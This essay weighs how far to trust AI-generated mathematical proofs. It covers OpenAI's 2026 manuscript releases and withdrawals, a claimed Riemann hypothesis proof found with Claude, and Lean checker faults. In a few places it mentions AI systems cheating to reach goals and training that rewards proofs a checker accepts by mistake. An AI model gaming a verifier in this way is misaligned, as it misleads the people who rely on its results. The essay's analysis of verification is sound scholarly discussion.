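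Some AI results need much less auditing. In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the model Claude Fable 5. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map has an inverse if a certain determinant, calculated from its derivatives, is a nonzero constant. Alpöge's map meets this condition but sends different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this by multiplying out polynomials and substituting the points, and other researchers verified it in Isabelle within a day.

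### The ten results of August 2026

On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results on long-standing problems in fields from coding theory to quantum information. A model produced the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then translated the results into Lean. According to the repository's metadata, none of the ten principal formal proofs contains the placeholder "sorry".

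The files specify Lean 4.32.0, which still had the kernel fault behind the Collatz "disproof". The proofs do not necessarily exploit the fault, and anyone can remove the doubt by rechecking them with a repaired kernel.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 reports on the ten chapters, collected by a review project in which they took part. They assessed how much the reviewers had checked but did not re-prove the results. They found no confirmed error in any main result, but three chapters had only one report each, and some reviewers had accepted steps without working through them.

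A reviewer first reported an error in chapter 6, which concerns quantum players who play many rounds of a game at once. One condition in the proof averages the probability of losing a further round, given that the players have won certain others. In the manuscript, the symbol for losing is the symbol for winning with a bar over it. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the condition appeared to be about winning. The objection was plausible for the altered formula and could even have led to a counterexample, but that formula was never in the manuscript. The reviewers withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

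Chapter 8, a claimed proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture, drew the most serious reservations. The conjecture limits the volume of a convex body whose centre of mass is its only interior point with whole-number coordinates. One reviewer asked for minor revisions. The other asked for major ones because several steps were too compressed for an independent reader to check. Neither found an error, but Sienicki and Sienicki classified the verification as incomplete.

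Later research supports some of the results without relying on OpenAI's proofs. Chapter 7 concerns the closest vector problem, which is to find how far a given point is from the nearest point of a regular grid. OpenAI claimed that even estimating this distance to within a factor of n^(1/400) is hard, where n measures the size of the problem. A later paper by Song raises the factor to nearly n^(1/8). When n is one million, those factors are about 1.035 and 5.6. A tighter estimate is at least as hard to find as a looser one, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's, provided that the definitions and assumptions match.

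The evidence about chapter 4 conflicts. OpenAI claimed to disprove Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them. A footnote in *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) relays an allegation that the disproof is invalid because it uses a group with an infinite centre (infinitely many of its elements commute with every element), which the conjecture excludes. According to the one report on this chapter, the construction is sound. Zhou, a researcher assisted by GPT-5.6 Sol, has separately constructed a pair of groups that refutes the conjecture. If the allegation is correct, OpenAI's stronger claim of an infinite family of such groups would lose its support, but the conjecture would still be false as long as Zhou's proof holds. Checking whether the formal statement excludes groups with an infinite centre would do much to settle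 the dispute.

Mathematicians have complained more about credit than correctness. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Liu's November notes mention the dispute over credit but no refutation of any of the ten results.

### The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Mathematicians want to know whether the equations' solution for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down in finite time. OpenAI claimed that it can if an outside force acts on the fluid. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, by the company's account, the model took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it. The Lean version has about 230,000 lines.

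The formal theorem has strong support because Lean users rechecked it with their own programs. The written paper has less support because Bastounis and colleagues found that parts of it differ from the Lean version. Many mathematicians also objected to how OpenAI presented the work. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports a joint statement with more than 8,000 signatures criticising the company for rushing the announcement without leaving time to write up the proof properly or cite earlier work.

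The behaviour of the Navier–Stokes equations is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Liu distinguishes OpenAI's result from the prize problem without a force. However, under Charles Fefferman's official description of the problem, a proof of breakdown under a force also qualifies if the force is smooth and meets certain other conditions. Clay's rules require publication in a recognised outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The Institute therefore could not award the prize for this proof before late 2028, and a kernel's acceptance does not shorten the wait.

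On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof, written with heavy use of AI, that solutions can break down without any force. It comes with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines. At the time of Liu's notes, nobody had checked the proof independently, and Buckmaster and Alpöge had not released the numerical part. If the proof is correct, the forced case may soon matter less, because breakdown would also be possible when a force is allowed, since the force can be zero.

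### The 722 manuscripts of October 2026

OpenAI's largest release followed on 6 October, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families. A family may include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. An unreleased model wrote the manuscripts after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time, and that OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version might contain faults.

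*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that roughly 42 per cent of the top-line results have Lean versions. If each family has one top-line result, about 156 results have Lean versions. The share of manuscripts may be different, because a family can contain several papers and Lean may cover only one of them.

Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, looked more closely at 38 families, chosen because their problems are famous. By 11 October, 19 had a label indicating a Lean version of the main result, and five others had one only for a companion result. Xie relied on these labels and did not compile the files. A labelled Lean version may also cover less than the family claims to prove. One family claims to prove the Mahler conjecture, which concerns the volumes of convex bodies, for all convex bodies, but its Lean version covers only those that are symmetric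 about a point.

At first, few people outside OpenAI had time to read much of the release. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Infobae reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and that only one had a Lean proof. He expected the community to need time before accepting the results.

### One wrong sign and three withdrawals

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, the day after the release. Its notice is in the release history of the online repository, which Nagashima (2026), in *ProofStudio*, cites in a short account of the withdrawals. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and that the other two used a construction that depended on it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372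 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it had found the problems in an internal audit.

A sign error can invalidate a proof because many arguments depend on terms cancelling. If a proof needs x − x, which is always 0, but the correct expression is x + x, the terms don't cancel and the next step is unsupported. Papers that build on the result are also unsupported where they depend on it, even if every step in them is valid.

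One of the withdrawn manuscripts claimed that Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional shapes called abelian varieties are algebraic. This roughly means that one can build the classes from smaller shapes defined by polynomial equations. The claim is a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of Clay's prize problems.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI described the changes as "proof repairs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and dependencies", plus one correction to an outdated citation. The repository then held 719 manuscripts, the number given in Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Liu's notes, written more than a month later, list the same three withdrawals and 14 revisions. OpenAI has said it will keep correcting the repository. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction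 Watch he suspected more errors would turn up.

### Why the withdrawals do not give an error rate

Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4 per cent) were withdrawn and 14 were revised, for a combined 2.4 per cent. Both figures leave out undetected errors, as the historical record does, so neither is an error rate. OpenAI announced these problems after one day, when hundreds of the manuscripts may not have been read by any expert.

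The three withdrawals came from a single mistake, so they are not independent failures, and the 14 revisions range from repaired proofs to a corrected citation. To estimate an error rate, someone would have to decide beforehand what counts as an error, choose a sample and have experts read all of it.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports an audit of 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem. The researchers used OSVerify, a tool they built in which one AI agent proposes possible errors and another judges whether each is real. The tool found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. Liu, one of the tool's developers, says the main conclusions survived revision.

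All 11 papers contained a real mistake, but none of the mistakes invalidated a paper's main conclusion. If the researchers had drawn the papers at random, this result would be good evidence that at least three quarters of the whole release contained such mistakes. But the sample consisted of papers on central problems, which are probably longer and harder than the rest, so the result may not apply to the others. The 11 papers could also contain more mistakes than were counted, because experts confirmed the errors that the tool reported and may not have looked for those it missed.

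These figures do not allow a fair comparison between manuscripts with Lean versions and those without. A fair comparison would require experts to search both groups equally hard for errors, and to separate mistakes in the written argument from false theorems. The ten August results all had Lean versions, and reviewers confirmed no errors in their main claims. In October, when most top-line results had no Lean version, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. This contrast is consistent with formal checking working, but OpenAI also chose the August results much more narrowly and had people prepare them, and either difference could explain part of it.

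Even a perfect comparison might overstate how much Lean improves the results. Shorter arguments, and those that use well-developed parts of Lean's library, may be easier for the model to formalise and may also contain fewer mistakes to begin with. A failed attempt at formalisation can also reveal a gap that the model then repairs in the written paper, in which case Lean has improved the proof even though the published version doesn't show it.

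### Whether OpenAI claimed anything impossible

The best-known claims in these releases answer open problems, so nobody had proved the opposite when OpenAI published them. Readers could not reject the proofs without reading them, as they could a proof that 2 + 2 = 5. First Proof's lemmas were true, so OpenAI's failed attempt was a flawed proof of a true statement, like Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem. The withdrawn claim about Weil classes may also be true, since it would follow from the Hodge conjecture.

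The revisions are less clear, because OpenAI's list includes "corrected statements", and a statement that needs correcting may have been false as first written. Omitting a condition can make a statement an impossible claim, even if nobody knows it at the time.

Known theorems can also show that a claim is impossible before anyone finds the faulty step. Xie's list includes a supposed counterexample to Kaplansky's direct-finiteness conjecture, which says that in certain algebras built from a group, if ab = 1 then ba = 1. Gábor Elek and Endre Szabó proved the conjecture in 2004 for all sofic groups, groups that finite permutations can approximate in a particular way. A counterexample therefore needs a non-sofic group. Mathematicians could have rejected OpenAI's claim without reading its proof if somebody had proved that every group is sofic, but one of the August results is that a non-sofic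 group exists, and other mathematicians have since used its method to construct more.

This kind of cross-check can expose a false claim but cannot confirm a true one, because two claims that agree may both be false. It is also weaker when one model produced both results, because the same misunderstanding could affect both.

### What OpenAI's choice of results leaves out

The October manuscripts are the results that OpenAI judged significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Auditors can examine these manuscripts, but they cannot learn from them how often the model produced a spurious proof while working on the 4,000 problems. If the model wrote 500 spurious proofs and OpenAI's checks removed 490, the release would contain ten. It would also contain ten if the model wrote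 only ten and the checks removed none. Someone who uses the model without those checks would encounter far more spurious proofs in the first case.

OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten problems in its August results, but Willison (2026) noted that it did not disclose how many other problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution. In October it disclosed the number of problems but not the prompts, and it had still not released the model. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, objected to the company's statement that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that he thought people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. The missing information affects what the release shows about the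 model's ability, but readers can check whether the proofs are valid without knowing how the model found them.

Audits of published results also show little about how a model responds to an impossible claim. OpenAI had no reason to publish attempts that ended in obvious nonsense, and a model that correctly refused to prove a false statement would produce no manuscript to audit. Outsiders can study this only by setting the problems themselves and counting every answer. First Proof did this with ten lemmas that its organisers knew to be true. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) similarly tests models on randomly sampled open conjectures, so that neither a developer nor a problem's fame determines which attempts people see.

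## How far to rely on a proof produced by AI

Most people who want to use an AI-written proof did not set the problem and cannot tell how many attempts failed. They must decide what to do with a single file or manuscript. On 20 November 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no ordinary paper. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof a day later. Yet Alpöge said he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

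No one could read a proof of that length in full. People disagree about how much this matters, partly because some want to know whether the claim is true and others want to know whether anyone has learned why it is true.

### De Moura's case for many checkers

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, thinks trust should come from many independent checkers that anyone can run and try to break. On this view, readers can run the proof file through a program that somebody else wrote, so they don't need to believe Anthropic or even Lean's developers.

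Dozens of people recompiled the Riemann proof without finding an error, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT published the most detailed record. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that he compiled all 175,187 files and then ran three separate checkers. One, con-leche, took just over three minutes. Another, lean4lean, at first failed on five files because they exceeded a limit on computing steps, but accepted them when he raised the limit.

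The checkers con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. This is the best answer so far to the worry that every checker might have a fault, but it still requires trusting whoever checks those formal proofs.

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) goes further than de Moura, calling Lean's compiler "an incorruptible referee" in a passage about AI systems that learn by searching for proofs the compiler accepts. But such training also rewards any bad proof that the compiler accepts by mistake. One side in a public wager, *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, argues that this kind of training consistently produces models that cheat, and that it would be silly to expect Lean to be an exception. The faults of summer 2026 support the sceptic's doubts about relying on any single checker, but they also support de Moura, because people found and repaired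 them in public.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* claims that the Riemann proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs. That is nearly right, but every checker could also have correctly accepted a proof of the wrong statement.

### DeMillo and Lipton on proofs that nobody understands

In 1979, the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which people read, criticise, generalise and use the proof. In November 2026, DeMillo and Lipton applied this view to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. They see a proof as a message from one person to others. They argue that a machine-verified file that nobody can read conveys only whether it has been verified, and so "fails to function as a proof at all".

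DeMillo and Lipton first warn that the formal statement of a serious open problem is complicated, and that an AI system that misunderstands the problem can produce a correct proof of a different statement. This warning is well founded, since AI systems have mistranslated many statements. But DeMillo and Lipton also predict that the work of correcting definitions will never end for truly interesting theorems. The Riemann proof is strong evidence against that, because Mathlib already contained a definition of the hypothesis, and Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.

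DeMillo and Lipton then ask who checks the checker. In 1984, the programmer Ken Thompson pointed out that inspecting a program's code is not enough, because the tools that compile and run it may be corrupt. They think the Collatz case supports this, and they blame nanoda's failure on "shared architectural blind spots". They are mistaken about that case, because Lean's notes trace nanoda's failure to an unrelated fault. Their general point still holds, because the two programs did share another fault that summer.

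The same question arises about human readers. Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, ran to hundreds of pages and relied on extensive computer calculations. According to The Indian Express's *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, referees at a leading journal could not certify the whole proof after years of review, and Hales turned to computer checking instead. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the number theorist Andrew Granville says he suspects problems even in some of the best-known human proofs. A fair comparison would therefore be between the errors that programs miss and those that readers miss, but nobody has a reliable figure for either.

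DeMillo and Lipton add that shared libraries make an undetected fault more dangerous. If one false lemma enters a library that everyone uses, people can derive anything from it, and they will build on the results. Lean's users can recheck a whole library after repairing a checker, which nobody could do with a century of journals. But they will do so only after somebody notices the fault.

In their last argument, they grant that the definitions are right, the checker is perfect and the claim is true, and ask, "So what?" They say a proof is valuable because other people can use its ideas on different problems, and an unreadable proof offers no such ideas. Better checkers do not resolve this objection, because it is about understanding.

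Even so, knowing only that a claim is true can be useful. Mathematicians have proved many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", and International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that a proof would immediately confirm a large body of them. For instance, Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers is guaranteed to give the right answer if a generalised version of the hypothesis holds. Someone who runs the test needs the guarantee, not the reason for it. DeMillo and Lipton argue that an interesting theorem of this form keeps its value whether or not its "if" part is true. That is a fair point about the theorem's ideas, but someone who needs its conclusion still has to know whether the "if" part is true.

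De Moura thinks that formal proofs can also help people understand. In his slides *Lean*, he describes a formal proof as a map in which a reader can click on any definition and trace what depends on it. If a later paper improves a constant from 12 to 11, the authors can change the number in the main theorem and see which steps need repair. His best example is a theorem by Peter Scholze, who had admitted to "some small lingering doubts" about it. A team led by Johan Commelin checked the proof in Lean. According to de Moura, they verified and simplified it "without fully understanding" it. Scholze said that Lean had helped people find their way through a jungle.

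That project shows that people can establish a theorem's truth before they fully understand its proof. It is weaker evidence that any formal proof will help readers follow the argument, because a team of mathematicians wrote that one with care. Alpöge said that his code compiles but contains a great deal of obvious rubbish. In a WIRED report carried by HeadTopics as *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, the mathematician Abhishek Saha said that knowing a proof exists is different from understanding it. He expected mathematicians to reduce the argument to fewer than 10,000 readable pages, and perhaps fewer than 1,000.

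DeMillo and Lipton propose a test in which AI developers choose one result, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send somebody to explain it and answer questions. This would show whether anyone at the company understands the proof. It would be a poor test of whether the theorem is true, since Voevodsky and Kapranov could have explained their false theorem very well.

### Tao's advice to mathematicians

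Terence Tao agrees with parts of both positions. He uses Lean in his own research, and according to de Moura's slides, using Lean revealed a small mistake in one of his papers. A step needed n − 3 to be positive, but Tao had assumed only that n was greater than 2, so the step failed when n was 3. He added a footnote to the published paper. DeMillo and Lipton credit him with the phrase "summer of Lean soundness bugs", from an October 2026 text on what mathematicians should know about Lean's reliability.

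Tao warns readers not to judge an AI proof by how professional it looks. He told Live Science that weak mathematicians used to be easy to spot because they wrote badly and emphasised the wrong things, but "AI has broken that signal". He also said AI systems given a goal "will cheat like crazy" to achieve it.

His rule of thumb, which is stricter than any formal check, is that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear and correct expert-level talk on it, with proper credit to earlier work. If nobody can explain a proof, he would regard it as incomplete even if a proof assistant has accepted it. By "incomplete" he means that the authors still have work to do, not that the proof is false.

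In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao complained that AI proofs cover routine steps at length and leave the new idea in one subsection, with no indication of which idea is new or what questions it raises. They also don't train anyone to solve the next problem. He thought that better instructions to the AI system could fix some of this, but that many users stop once they have a solution that Lean has verified.

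*From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) summarises his broader reason for the advice, which is that proofs were once scarce and may soon be abundant, so the hard work will be verifying them, explaining them and fitting them into existing theory. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October 2026, he said that further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" was now harming mathematics. He also fears that an unexplained solution discourages people from looking for a more illuminating one.

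Tao's rule would have delayed the Riemann proof, which uses methods that Alpöge admits he does not fully understand. But within two days of the announcement, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo released a draft guide to those methods. So publishing an unexplained proof can help people explain it, at least if the problem is famous enough to attract experts. The rule makes more sense for hundreds of manuscripts that few people have time to read. For other proofs, it may be enough for authors to say plainly which parts they understand.

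### How to check a proof

A reader can use five checks to judge whether a claim is true, and each can catch a failure that the others miss.

1. Read the formal statement and every definition it uses. This catches proofs of the wrong claim. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function is zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes the point 1, where the function has no value in ordinary mathematics but Lean has to assign one. The reader should look for unproved premises as well. A mathematician quoted by skybrian examined an AI-written formal proof of a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős. The file proved that the counterexample follows from a deep theorem of number theory, whose own proof takes more than 100 pages and was not included.
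2. List the axioms. This catches missing steps, added assumptions and reliance on compiled code. Sutherland found only Lean's three standard axioms behind the five main theorems in Alpöge's files.
3. Recheck the proof in isolation, with current versions of independent checkers. This catches soundness bugs and tampering. The people who checked the Riemann proof exported it to a file that contains no runnable code, so nothing in the original files could interfere with the checkers. Isolation alone is not enough, because some kernel faults survive the export.
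4. Compare the claim with known theorems. A conflict shows that something is wrong, even if every program has accepted the file and nobody can find the error. The reader has to distinguish theorems from expectations. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Most experts had assumed that the hypothesis was true, but nobody had proved it, so their surprise was a reason to check the disproof carefully and not a reason to reject it.
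5. Ask experts to read the decisive steps. This is the main protection for a proof with no formal version. If there is a formal version, it catches mistakes in the written argument that the formal proof avoids. Experts should start with the steps that are new or that carry most of the argument, since they are unlikely to have time for everything.

The order can change. For example, if a claim contradicts an established theorem, there is little point in spending a week on its definitions except to find the error.

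Outsiders cannot carry out these checks on a secret proof. OpenAI says its model has proved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company is withholding the 1,147-page argument while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, everyone else can rely only on the company's word and the committee's reputation.

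### What a checker's acceptance adds

An example with invented numbers shows how much a checker's acceptance of a proof should raise a reader's confidence in the claim. Suppose AI systems attempt to prove 100,000 claims, of which 1 per cent are true. For each true claim, there is a 20 per cent chance that the system finds a real proof and the checker accepts it. For each false claim, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the checker accepts a spurious proof because of a bug, a hidden axiom or a mistranslated statement.

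- Of the 1,000 true claims, the checker accepts proofs of 200.
- Of the 99,000 false claims, it accepts "proofs" of 99.

Of the 299 accepted claims, 200 are true, so acceptance raises the probability that a claim is true from 1 per cent to about 67 per cent. A third of the accepted claims are still false because there were so many more false claims to begin with.

Suppose a second checker passes every real proof and rejects nine in ten of the spurious proofs that passed the first. All 200 true claims and about 10 false ones remain, so the probability that a remaining claim is true rises to about 95 per cent.

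The second figure depends on how the proofs were chosen. If the AI systems had searched for files that pass both checkers, all 99 spurious proofs might also pass the second, leaving the probability at 67 per cent. Repeated attempts are a problem even with one checker. If a system makes 100 independent attempts at each false claim, the chance that at least one passes rises from 0.1 to about 9.5 per cent, and the checker accepts some 9,400 false claims. Even if the extra attempts also produced proofs of all 1,000 true claims, only about 10 per cent of the accepted claims would be true.

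The second checker's value also depends on why the 99 spurious proofs passed. Suppose 90 of them are valid proofs of mistranslated statements and nine exploit bugs. The second checker would test the proofs against the same formal statements, so it would catch none of the 90. If it caught nine in ten of the others, the probability would rise only from 67 to 69 per cent. A person who read the statements and caught nine in ten of the mistranslations would raise it much further, to about 92 per cent.

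The share of accepted claims that are true also depends on how likely the claims were to be true at the start. Mathematicians had long expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, for example. If 90 per cent of the claims had been true at the start, the first checker would have accepted 18,000 true claims and 10 false ones, so more than 99.9 per cent of the accepted claims would be true. The share of valid proofs could be lower, because a true claim can have a spurious proof, as the four colour theorem did.

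If a checker accepts a proof of a claim that someone has already refuted, that is evidence of a fault. A cautious reader might allow one chance in a million that the refutation is wrong. With the numbers for the first checker, acceptance multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 200, raising its chance to about one in 5,000. For 2 + 2 = 5, whose refutation takes a few lines, one in a million is far too high a starting estimate. The reader should stop relying on that checker until somebody finds the cause of the fault.

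### Matching reliance to the cost of a mistake

Whether a probability of 95 per cent is enough depends on the cost of a mistake and the cost of further checking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that further checking would cost £10,000 and would reveal any error. If a mistake would cost £50,000, the expected loss from relying on the claim is 5 per cent of £50,000, or £2,500, so the checking is not worth its price. If a mistake would cost £5 million, the expected loss rises to £250,000, and the checking is worth paying for.

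A mathematician deciding what to work on next can act on a claim that has passed few checks, since the worst likely result is some wasted time. A mathematician who builds a paper on such a claim should state that the paper depends on it, so readers can find the affected results if the claim fails. OpenAI had to withdraw two other manuscripts because they used a construction from a flawed one.

Mistakes can do much more damage in software. In *After reinventing maths, can AI fix software bugs?*, Metz describes companies that want to use AI systems and Lean to prove that programs have no dangerous faults. Someone must first specify exactly how the program should behave, but designers cannot anticipate everything that will happen once people use it. A mathematical conjecture usually has a settled meaning before anyone tries to prove it, but a program's specification may be new, long and incomplete.

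A correct proof about a program does not cover whatever the program runs on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes reports feeding many unusual inputs to a verified version of zlib, a data compression library, and finding a memory error in Lean's runtime system, the code that supports compiled Lean programs. Anyone who relies on such a proof to protect money or lives should therefore also test the finished program and limit the damage a failure could do.

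Institutions can also set their own standards. On 22 November, the day after the Lean and Mathlib communities endorsed the proof, the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. Its prize rules require a long wait, but a number theorist who wants to use the result has no reason to follow them.
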